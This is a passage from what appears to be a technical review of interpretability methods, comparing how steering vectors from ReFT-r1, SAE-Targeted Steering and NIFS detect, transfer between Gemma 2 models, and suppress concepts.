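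ReFT-r1 vectors can reasonably be called features in this broader sense. They detect their concepts in new texts, and they seem to reflect a structure that different models share. Wu and colleagues fitted a single linear map with an offset from the vectors of Gemma 2 2B to those of Gemma 2 9B, then applied it to 500 held-out concepts. In the larger model, the converted vectors had an average AUROC of 0.974 and a steering score of 0.541, compared with a steering score of 0.630 for vectors trained there directly. Arbitrary vectors that happened to work would be unlikely to transfer so well, although the same language model wrote the concept examples for both models.

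Removing a direction is a stricter test than adding it, because removal can only affect the output if the model was already using that direction. Wu, Yu and colleagues found that their trained interventions could also suppress concepts, even when users tried to get around this with adversarial prompts. This suggests that training can find directions the model itself uses, though the training objective explicitly rewarded suppression.

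The vectors from SAE-Targeted Steering take their meaning from the feature they target, and Chalnev and colleagues didn't test whether the vectors themselves detect anything. A NIFS vector is a mixture of features, each with a readable label, but no single label describes the mixture. The regularised SAE is still read as having one feature per concept, but more than a third of the sampled features had no valid label.
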